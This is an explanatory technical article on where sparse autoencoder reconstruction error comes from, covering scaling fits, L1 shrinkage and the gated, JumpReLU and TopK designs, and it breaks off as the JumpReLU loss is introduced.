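# How much sparse autoencoder reconstruction error comes from training

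## What is reconstruction error, and when is training to blame for it?

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and several thousand in larger models. The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. Researchers train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on many activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list, the dictionary. When this works, many vectors in the dictionary correspond to something recognisable, such as profanity or text inside quotation marks. SAEs have become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to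 work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

The sum does not match the activation exactly, and the difference is the reconstruction error. It can be two fifths of the variance or more in some SAEs on GPT-4. How much this matters depends on where the error comes from. If better training would remove it, it is an engineering problem. If it would remain even after perfect training, then either some of the information in the model's activations does not fit into a sparse sum over a dictionary of that size, or no simple encoder can find the sum.

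### Activations as sparse sums

SAEs rest on an assumption about activations, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept a model uses has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever concepts are present:

x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_N v_N + b

Here x is the activation, each v is a direction of length one, each c is the strength of a concept on this token, and b is a constant offset. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by requiring that the strengths are never negative and that each is zero on at least a set share of inputs. The number of directions N can exceed the number of entries in x, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, but they interfere little because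 few are active at once.

An SAE has to recover both the directions and the strengths from the activations alone. It does so in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which compares the activation with n encoder directions, the rows of W_enc. The function σ then sets every weak response to zero. In the simplest design σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z has one entry for each of the n hidden units, or latents. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each active latent by its decoder direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The decoder directions form the dictionary, and n is its width.

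Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights to lower a loss, averaged over the training activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, with weight λ. For years the usual penalty was the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' activations. Some later designs, such as TopK, build sparsity into σ and drop the penalty. Many recipes also add a term meant to keep every latent in use.

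### Measuring the error

Two numbers describe how well a trained SAE does. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − ‖E x‖²)

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than predicting the average activation for every input. Some authors report explained variance, which is one minus the FVU. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports a normalised squared error equivalent to the FVU.

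A small example shows how sparsity trades off against reconstruction error. Take the activation 4v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃, where the three directions are orthogonal unit vectors, so its squared length is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. Suppose the activations have mean zero and variance 21, and that this one is typical. With one active latent, an SAE does best by keeping 4v₁, which leaves a squared error of 4 + 1 = 5 and an FVU of 5/21 ≈ 0.24. With two, it can also keep 2v₂, which reduces the error to 1 and the FVU to about 0.05. With three, the error is zero, but the representation is no longer sparse.

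An FVU means little without the SAE's L0 and width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent, by having a latent for every point in the space, and nobody would learn anything from it. Only a comparison at equal width and equal L0 can show that training caused an error.

### How the error falls with width

In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained a range of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped falling, and fitted one formula to the results. With n for the width, k for the number of active latents and natural logarithms throughout, it reads:

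L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the normalised squared error, here the FVU.

The first term is reducible because it shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second term, which does not contain n, is the error floor, the level the error approaches as width increases. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a term, but found that including it made their fits substantially better. They suggested unstructured noise in the activations as a possible cause.

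For k = 32, ln k is 3.466. The exponent on n is then −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.163, the factor in front of it is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = 1.49, and the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = 0.199. The formula reduces to

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.199

which gives these values:

| Width n | Reducible term | Error floor | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.308 | 0.199 | 0.507 |
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
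| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |

Doubling the width cuts the reducible term by only about 11%, and halving that term requires a dictionary some 70 times wider. Above roughly 240,000 latents, the floor makes up more than half of the error. Allowing more active latents improves the reducible term more than the floor. At k = 128, the exponent steepens to −0.221, while the floor only falls to 0.177.

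The formula holds only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of entries in the activation. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence and left it out of the series. The general shape does not depend on GPT-4. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) also fitted a power law plus a constant to SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

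The formula describes SAEs trained with one recipe, so its reducible term and floor don't separate error caused by training from error caused by the activations. A flaw in that recipe would add to the floor if it caused the same error at every width, and to the reducible term if its effect shrank as width increased. Separating the faults of training from everything else requires dividing the error differently.

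### Four parts of the error

Fix a width and an L0, and consider four values of the FVU.

- F₁ is the lowest FVU that any dictionary of that width allows when an unlimited search picks the best sparse code for every activation.
- F₂ is the lowest FVU that any SAE can reach, its codes coming from one linear layer and a threshold.
- F₃ is the FVU of the SAE at the exact minimum of its training loss, with λ set to give the right L0.
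- F₄ is the FVU of the SAE that training in fact produced.

The error of the trained SAE is then

F₄ = F₁ + (F₂ − F₁) + (F₃ − F₂) + (F₄ − F₃)

The first part is the best possible error at that width and L0. The other three are the encoder limit, the loss bias and the search failure. The four parts add up to the total error because the intermediate values cancel. The loss bias and the search failure together make up the optimization shortfall, which is the error that a better-trained SAE of the same width and L0 would not have. Only F₄ can be observed directly. F₁, F₂ and F₃ are minima of problems that nobody can solve exactly at the scale of a language model, so all evidence about them is indirect.

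The encoder limit arises because the encoder must produce its code in one pass. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even where recovery is possible in principle. Suppose the activation has two entries and there are three directions, any two of which may be active. The encoder's responses before thresholding all lie in a plane, but the codes it should return occupy three dimensions, and no threshold applied to one response at a time can correct this. An algorithm that solves for each code separately does not have this limit. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate that for a million directions with 100 active at once, about 920 dimensions would be enough for such an algorithm, which is fewer than many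 language models have.

The theorem shows that the limit is above zero, but not how large it is. When O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 activations, an encoder with an extra hidden layer reached a normalised error of 0.055 at an L0 of 31, against 0.061 at an L0 of 36 for the ordinary SAE. Some of this modest gain may come from training, since the two runs ended with different shares of unused latents. Here, *encoder limit* means only the error that no amount of training could remove. The gap measured in practice also includes error from imperfect training. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that this gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

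Loss bias arises when the SAE with the lowest loss is not the one with the lowest error. The main case is shrinkage, where an L1 penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate latent activations. Suppose the dictionary in the example above stays at v₁, v₂ and v₃, and λ is 2. The faithful two-latent code (4, 2, 0) has a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 12, for a loss of 13. The code (3, 1, 0) has a squared error of 3 and a penalty of 8, for a loss of 11, which is the lowest possible. Perfect training would therefore produce an error three times as large as necessary at the same L0.

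Search failure is anything that keeps gradient descent from reaching the minimum of its own loss. It includes dead latents, which have stopped firing on any input, as well as poor starting points and local minima. Tang and colleagues give a small example with both a dead latent and a stuck solution. There are two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. One latent per input would reconstruct both perfectly. But if the first latent fires on both inputs and the second on neither, the SAE reconstructs both as (½, ½). The gradient is zero there, so training stops. If the two inputs are equally common, (½, ½) is their average, so the FVU is 1 when it could have been 0.

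Search failure, unlike the encoder limit and the loss bias, can be negative. Suppose that training with the L1 penalty stops early, at the code (3.5, 1.5, 0). The loss is 11.5, above the minimum of 11, but the squared error is 1.5 instead of 3. With the dictionary held fixed and an encoder limit of zero, the four parts sum to 1 + 0 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. The search failure of −1.5 offsets most of the loss bias of 2. A better optimizer can therefore make reconstruction worse when the loss is biased, which is why loss bias and search failure need separate names.

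### Four tests for the fault of training

Evidence about the hidden parts comes from four kinds of experiment. The most direct is to keep width and L0 fixed and change the training, for example by swapping the penalty, starting from other weights or reviving dead latents. If the FVU falls, the old SAE had at least that much avoidable error. A change that brings no gain doesn't show that the error was unavoidable, since a different change might have worked. Some changes also replace the function σ, which alters what the encoder can express, so part of the gain may come from a change in the encoder limit rather than from better training.

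Another approach is to freeze the dictionary and recompute the codes. Gao and colleagues used a narrow version, in which the encoder still decides which latents are active and only their strengths change, so any improvement comes from correcting wrong strengths, mainly shrinkage. The broad version also chooses the latents again. Engels and colleagues did this for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models, and cut the total FVU by 3 to 5%. This suggests that the whole encoder side (its built-in limit, any remaining shrinkage and any poor training of the encoder) accounts for little of the error on those dictionaries, although their greedy search algorithm may have missed better codes. The test also can't detect a bad dictionary, which may be the larger problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found on synthetic data that recomputing the codes for an SAE's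 dictionary hardly improved the recovery of the true strengths, because the learned directions were wrong.

SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different dictionaries, so gradient descent does not always reach the same minimum. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. This is limited evidence of search failure, because different dictionaries can reconstruct equally well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, have since found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of what matters for reconstruction, while each unstable latent contributes little. The spread of the FVU across seeds is better evidence, because any error a run has beyond that of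 the best run at equal L0 was avoidable. However, this spread does not reveal failures common to all seeds.

To test whether an SAE is responsible for its errors, researchers use planted data, which are synthetic activations built from sparse directions that the experimenter has chosen. The linear representation hypothesis is true of these activations by design, so they can't be the cause of the SAE's errors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also gave the true dictionary to an algorithm that solves for each code separately, which is impossible with real activations. The recovered strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.95 or better for every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000. The task was therefore solvable, and the SAEs' failure at it was due to the SAEs rather than the data.

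Results on planted data apply to real activations only if the two are similar, and early planted datasets had only a handful of independent directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger one in *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 correlated and hierarchical directions in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. They treat it as a minimum requirement, because an SAE design that fails on data that meet its assumptions is unlikely to work on a language model. They also recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on it, since real dictionaries presumably have fewer latents than there are true directions. Even a perfect SAE of that width would leave some error, so a nonzero FVU on this benchmark isn't enough to show that training is at fault.

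## Why does an L1 penalty shrink activations, and how much error does that cause?

In early 2024, the standard recipe for training SAEs included an L1 penalty, whose best-known side effect was shrinkage. Training aims for a good reconstruction from few active latents. Gradient descent can't minimize the number of active latents directly, because a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the recipe penalizes the sum of their activations instead. Switching latents off lowers that sum, as intended, but so does keeping them on at lower values, which worsens the reconstruction without making the code any sparser. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) attributes shrinkage to this mismatch between the aim and the penalty.

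### One latent

Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length one, and an activation that is x times that direction. The latent's own activation a should then equal x. The loss on this token is

(a − x)² + λ|a|

For positive a, the derivative is 2(a − x) + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, that value would be negative, which a ReLU does not allow, and the loss is lowest at zero. The best activation is therefore

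a = x − λ/2 if x > λ/2, and a = 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. With λ = 0.4 and x = 1, it gives a = 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a loss of 0.36. The correct activation of 1 has no error but a penalty of 0.40, so its loss is higher. Lowering the activation below x by a small amount δ reduces the penalty by λδ and adds δ² to the error. This lowers the total loss at first, but further reductions stop helping once δ reaches λ/2.

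A ReLU encoder can reproduce the rule exactly, with a weight of one and a bias of −λ/2, so better optimization would not remove the shrinkage.

The amount lost does not depend on x. A latent that should be 5 loses 4% of its value and one that should be 0.5 loses 40%, but each adds 0.04 to the squared error. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same rule for a loss that divides the squared error by the number of entries d in the activation. With penalty weight c, each latent loses cd/2. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 512 entries per activation, at c = 0.002, so by this rule each active latent loses 0.512. The amount lost also does not depend on how often the concept appears, because the error and the penalty both arise only on tokens where the concept is present.

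### Several latents at once

If the directions of the active latents are at right angles, the rule applies to each latent separately, and shrinkage adds λ²/4 to the squared error for each one. In real dictionaries, many directions overlap. When two active latents point partly the same way, shrinking one also leaves a shortfall along the other's direction, so the error grows faster as they shrink, and each activation loses less than λ/2. When they point partly away from each other, their shortfalls partly cancel in the reconstruction, and each activation loses more than λ/2.

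Overlap also means that an SAE needs a stronger penalty. When a concept is present, latents with similar directions respond to it even though their own concepts are absent. The penalty has to be strong enough to keep them inactive, but a stronger penalty also causes more shrinkage in the latents that should be active. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, give this as the reason for severe shrinkage in L1 SAEs on language models. They treat such an SAE as a fast approximation to the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. The classical guarantee that the Lasso selects the right variables holds only if the absent variables don't correlate too strongly with the present ones. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the large dictionaries used for language models necessarily violate this condition.

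Selecting the correct latents does not prevent shrinkage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that lowering activations can still reduce the L1 loss even when the correct set of active latents is already known. Statisticians have long addressed this problem by using the Lasso to choose variables and then refitting their coefficients without the penalty. Wright and Sharkey note that this method resembles their own fix for SAEs.

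### Fixing the decoder norm

The derivation assumed a decoder direction of length one. Without such a constraint, an SAE can double a latent's decoder vector and halve its activation, which halves the penalty on that latent and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the decoder vector in the example has length 10, the loss is lowest at an activation of 0.098, which gives a reconstruction of 0.98 and a squared error of 0.0004. Shrinkage almost disappears, but so does the pressure towards sparsity, because the latent is now active for any x above 0.02 instead of 0.2.

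Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore hold every decoder vector at length one. Another solution is to include the length in the penalty, as λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i. This penalty stays the same however the SAE divides a latent's contribution between its activation and its decoder vector. Both solutions restore the shrinkage along with the sparsity. Holding the length at one also fixes the scale of the activations, whereas including it in the penalty leaves that scale arbitrary. According to the survey, an activation of 1 in two dictionaries need not mean an equal contribution to the reconstruction, so comparisons should state the decoder norms.

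### Measuring shrinkage

Nobody knows the true strengths of the concepts in a language model's activations, so researchers have to infer shrinkage from the reconstructions. The simplest measure is the ratio of norms, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the activation. Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each layer of Pythia-70m and found average ratios between 0.84 and 0.89 in layers 1 to 5, and 0.995 in layer 6.

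Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a different measure, the relative reconstruction bias γ. It is the value of g that minimizes

E‖x̂/g − x‖²

so 1/γ is the factor by which all reconstructions should grow or shrink to fit the activations best. Setting the derivative to zero gives

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

γ is 1 when an SAE's reconstructions have the best overall scale, and shrinkage pushes it below 1. In the one-latent example, γ = 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, so the reconstruction should be 1.25 times as large. This is the corrected form of the measure; Sam Marks pointed out an error in the derivation in an earlier version of the paper.

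It matters which of the two vectors the fit rescales. Looking for the multiple of the activation that lies closest to the reconstruction gives E[x̂ · x]/E‖x‖² instead, and this number is below 1 for every imperfect SAE with γ = 1. The activation 4v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃ from the earlier example, with two active latents and λ = 2, shows how the measures differ:

| Code | Squared error | Ratio of norms | γ |
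|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: (4, 2, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Shrunken: (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Multiplying the shrunken code by 1/γ = 1.4 gives (4.2, 1.4, 0) and reduces the squared error from 3 to 1.4. No single factor can reduce it to 1, because the penalty subtracted the same amount from both latents and the weaker one needs a larger factor to correct it. γ can therefore indicate an overall bias, but it understates the error that unequal shrinkage causes.

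On real activations, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for L1 SAEs on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-70m. On the one-layer model, γ fell further as λ increased, as the soft-threshold rule predicts.

### A smaller norm without shrinkage

A reconstruction can be shorter than the activation even if nothing has shrunk. When γ is 1, E[x̂ · x] equals E‖x̂‖², and expanding the squared error gives

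E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²

Anything the SAE leaves out also shortens its reconstruction. The faithful code in the table has a squared length of 20, which is the activation's squared length of 21 minus the squared error of 1.

The difference matters when interpreting a result from Engels and colleagues, who report that Gemma Scope reconstructions have a norm about 10% smaller than the activations. Those SAEs do not use an L1 penalty; they penalize the number of active latents, not their size. If the activations have mean zero, dividing the equation above by E‖x‖² gives a ratio of norms of √(1 − FVU), which is √0.81 = 0.9 at an FVU of 0.19. This is a calculation, not a measurement, but it means that a least-squares reconstruction with no bias would show the same 10% shortfall. The calculation ignores the mean, which an SAE can reproduce through its constant offset without using any latents.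 If the mean supplied half of E‖x‖², the same FVU would account for a shortfall of only about 5%, and the rest would need another explanation.

The same correction helps interpret more recent numbers. Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-70m and found that L1 SAEs lost up to about 25% of magnitude at an L0 of about 22. They also report a shrinkage score of 0.954 for TopK SAEs with 128 active latents, where 1 means no shrinkage, although TopK has no penalty that could cause shrinkage. These TopK SAEs explained 90.4% of the variance. If the score is a ratio of norms, an unbiased reconstruction that explained this much variance would score √0.904, or 0.951, which is almost exactly the reported value. Some of the 25% loss in L1 SAEs may also come from incomplete reconstruction. TopK SAEs on the same activations explained 68% of the variance at an L0 of 16 and 76%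 at an L0 of 32, so even unbiased reconstructions would be about 18% and 13% too short.

Chaudhry and colleagues also tested their own design, which weakens the L1 penalty on frequently active latents and adds a penalty on squared activations. It was meant to eliminate shrinkage, but it scored only 0.876 at an L0 of about 128. Its explained variance of 0.854 would by itself give a score of √0.854 = 0.924. On this reading, some true shrinkage remains, and the squared penalty is a likely cause because it also pushes activations down.

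### How much error shrinkage causes

Shrinkage that looks large as a ratio of norms can add little squared error. If every reconstruction is too short by the same factor γ, the best rescaling reduces mean squared error by (1/γ − 1)² times the reconstructions' mean squared length. That is about 1% of the mean squared length for γ = 0.9 and about 11% for γ = 0.75.

Wright and Sharkey measured the gain directly. They added one adjustable factor per latent between encoder and decoder, froze the encoder so that the same latents stayed active, and trained on 100 million tokens without the sparsity penalty. Besides the squared error, they recorded the perplexity gap. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and the gap is the increase when the reconstruction replaces the activation inside the model. The averages over the six layers were:

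| What the extra training could change | Cut in squared error | Cut in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (ordinary training continued) | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| One factor per latent | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Factors and decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Continuing the ordinary training made almost no difference, so the original SAEs had mostly converged and the gains came from removing the penalty. At least 6% of the squared error on these SAEs was therefore loss bias. The true share is probably higher, because rescaling can't fully restore a latent whose strength varies. It multiplies the latent's activation by the same factor on every token, whereas the penalty subtracts a constant. Wright and Sharkey also tried training the encoder without the penalty, but many more latents then became active, so the SAEs could no longer be compared at equal L0.

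The per-layer results show that the ratio of norms is an unreliable guide to this error. In layer 6, where the ratio was already 0.995, training the factors and the decoder cut the squared error by 12%, as much as in any other layer. In layers 1 to 5, the same training raised the ratio only to between 0.92 and 0.98. Wright and Sharkey suggest that missing features could explain why the ratio remained below 1, which agrees with the equation for an unbiased reconstruction.

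The soft-threshold rule predicts that weaker latents need larger correction factors, regardless of how often they fire. In layer 5, weaker latents did tend to need larger factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of activation strength. Contrary to the rule, latents that fire more frequently also tended to need larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79 between the factor and the logarithm of frequency. One possible reason is that frequent latents fire together with others more often, and the rule for a single latent is no longer exact when they do.

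Noise in the encoder can also make activations too low, independently of the penalty. If other directions interfere with the encoder's response to a concept, the response becomes noisy, and the best prediction of the concept's strength from a noisy signal is smaller than the true strength. Wright and Sharkey expected this effect, which statisticians call regression dilution, to be greatest for rare concepts. Their repair can't remove it because the noise enters through the encoder, so the resulting error is part of the encoder limit or of poor encoder training.

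A more recent test on planted data found a much larger effect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. At an L0 of about 4, the L1 SAE had a reconstruction loss of 0.0143, versus 0.0106 for TopK. Bal then kept the active latents fixed and re-optimized their magnitudes, the same kind of test Gao and colleagues used. This recovered 91.2% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap and raised its magnitudes by 22.5%, compared with a change of −0.05% for TopK.

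Bal's 91% and Wright and Sharkey's 6% are consistent with each other. Bal could adjust magnitudes more freely than one factor per latent allows. The toy SAE had also already found directions close to most of the 22 features, so low magnitudes caused most of the remaining error. An SAE with 2,048 latents on a language model presumably lacks many directions altogether, and correcting the strengths of its existing latents doesn't remove the resulting error. The L1 penalty may also have led training to worse encoder and decoder directions, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue. Neither magnitude correction would reveal that part of the loss bias.

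### Errors that shrinkage does not explain

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors harm a language model more than their size would suggest. He used SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. For 2 million tokens, he replaced the activation with its reconstruction and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. He measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. As a baseline, he repeated this with a random point at the same distance from the original activation as the reconstruction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later repeated the experiment with other baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

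The reconstruction changed the predictions more than the random point did, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Errors on many tokens might have compounded, so Gurnee also replaced the activation of only one token. The residual-stream SAEs still produced more than twice the KL divergence of the random point on that token.

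To test for shrinkage, Gurnee kept the direction of the original activation and reduced its length to that of the reconstruction. The KL divergence was almost zero. When he instead stretched the reconstruction to the length of the activation, the KL divergence stayed high and rose slightly, as did the squared error. This rise would be expected if much of the missing length came from incomplete reconstruction, because stretching an unbiased reconstruction always moves it further from the activation. These controls rule out lost overall length as the cause of the high KL divergence, but not unequal shrinkage across latents, which also slightly changes the reconstruction's direction. The fall in Wright and Sharkey's perplexity gap suggests that correcting individual latents helps the model.

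Later work questioned the random baseline. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but a random point spreads its error equally over all of them, including many that may hardly affect the model. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved the original activation towards random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Lee and Heimersheim found that this also subtracts part of the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. To avoid this, they moved the original activation along the difference between two other activations, which were either real or random with matched covariance.

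With these baselines, the KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstruction, and in layer 6 it was nearly the same. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that SAE errors no longer look pathologically large, though the results still differed considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues summarize the replies as saying that the effect disappears, which is somewhat stronger than Lee and Heimersheim's own account. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) also support the objection in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes towards activations the model itself produces than to changes in random directions. The dispute is about how harmful SAE errors are compared with other errors of the same size. It doesn't affect Gurnee's control for length, which doesn't depend on a random baseline.

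Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict SAE errors from the activation, which gave them another way to check for shrinkage. If the map only undid shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine close to 1. For Gemma Scope the cosine was about 0.5. This means only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lies along the activation, so the map can't mainly be restoring a lost overall scale.

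This check works best for shrinkage that is proportional to strength. An L1 penalty subtracts equal amounts from strong and weak latents, so the resulting error does not point exactly along the activation. In the example with λ = 2, shrinkage removes v₁ + v₂ from the reconstruction, which has a cosine of 0.93 with the activation. The cosine would be lower if the strengths were more unequal, so a cosine of 0.5 would be weaker evidence if the SAE were trained with an L1 penalty. Gemma Scope's penalty does not depend on the size of the activations, so this kind of shrinkage is unlikely to explain its errors.

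## How do gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders avoid shrinkage, and how much error do they remove?

In a ReLU encoder, lowering a latent's bias keeps the latent inactive when its concept is absent, but also lowers its activation when the concept is present. Three designs from 2024 separate whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires. Gated SAEs compute the two separately, JumpReLU SAEs learn a cut-off for each latent, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest values.

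A small example shows the difference. Suppose an encoder has five latents, and one activation gives these pre-activations, the values that go into σ:

(3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2)

Only the first two concepts are present. Their strengths are 3.0 and 1.2, and their directions are at right angles. The 0.4 and 0.3 are interference from overlapping directions. A ReLU alone would leave four latents active.

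| Design | Treatment of the pre-activations | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU trained with L1 | The bias subtracts 0.4 from each | (2.6, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 0.32 |
| Gated | A gate with a bias of −0.4 selects the latents, and a separate path gives their strengths | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | Values of 0.5 or less become zero | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | All but the two largest become zero | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

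JumpReLU and TopK differ on other tokens. If a third concept raises the third pre-activation to 0.9, JumpReLU keeps three latents, while TopK still keeps two and omits the third concept. If only the first concept is present and the pre-activations are (3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.2), JumpReLU keeps only the first latent, while TopK also keeps the second, at 0.4, even though its concept is absent.

### Gated SAEs

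The gated encoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes

π = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

z = 1[π > 0] · ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The expression 1[π > 0] is one for latents whose gate value is positive and zero for the rest. Two separate encoder matrices would increase the number of parameters by half, so the two paths share their directions. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate times a learned positive factor, so each latent needs only two more parameters than in a ReLU SAE. Separate matrices can express more, but they gave slightly worse results in a test on a one-layer model.

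The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate values. It shrinks them, but they affect the code only through whether they are positive, so the penalty doesn't shrink the strengths in the code. The step from closed to open has no useful gradient, so the reconstruction error in the first term can't train the gate. With the penalty alone, every gate would close. The third term counteracts this by decoding the gate values and penalizing the error of that second reconstruction. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values can't influence the dictionary. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this term change the decoder too, reconstruction got worse.

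They compared gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B and on Gemma-7B, an open Google model. Their main measure was loss recovered, which describes how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. It is 100% if the prediction loss does not rise at all and 0% if it rises as much as when zeros replace the activation. Zeros are a very lenient baseline. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, and yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The increase in prediction loss is more informative, and the tables for Gemma-7B allow a comparison at almost equal L0:

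| Site in layer 20 | L0 (L1 / gated) | Loss increase, L1 | Loss increase, gated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8 / 28.0 | 0.4855 | 0.2505 | 48% |
| MLP output | 24.5 / 24.4 | 0.0252 | 0.0177 | 30% |
| Attention output | 18.7 / 18.7 | 0.0065 | 0.0040 | 38% |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 SAEs 196,608 latents and the gated SAEs 131,072, because a training step for a gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute. The larger number of latents favours the L1 SAEs in this comparison. Dead latents don't explain the result on the residual stream, because the L1 SAE still had more latents in use there, about 174,000 compared with about 129,000 for the gated SAE.

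The same tables support the claim that gated SAEs often need half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. On the residual stream, a gated SAE with an L0 of 12.3 recovered 97.1% of the loss, the same as the L1 SAE with an L0 of 27.8. On the attention output, a gated SAE with an L0 of 14.8 matched an L1 SAE with an L0 of 32.6. On the MLP output, a gated SAE with an L0 of 24.4 did slightly better than an L1 SAE with an L0 of 56.8.

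Results at other layers were less consistent. In layer 27, the residual-stream SAEs recovered 85% of the loss with gates and 47% without. Fewer than 2% of the L1 SAE's latents were in use, however, so the gap reflects dead latents as well as shrinkage. For the attention output of layer 13, a gated SAE recovered 77% of the loss at an L0 of 13 but only 64% at an L0 of 28. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute such reversals at some sites to difficulties in training. But zeroing the layer 13 attention output raises the model's loss by only 0.014, so small differences there look large as percentages.

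These figures all concern the model's predictions. They can't be converted into FVU, because an SAE can reduce the prediction loss by more or less than it reduces the squared error.

### JumpReLU and the gradient of a threshold

With shared directions, a gated encoder computes the same function as a single linear layer followed by a JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(p) = p if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here p is a pre-activation and θ is a positive threshold that each latent learns for itself. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept this function and replaced the gated loss with a simpler one:

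loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

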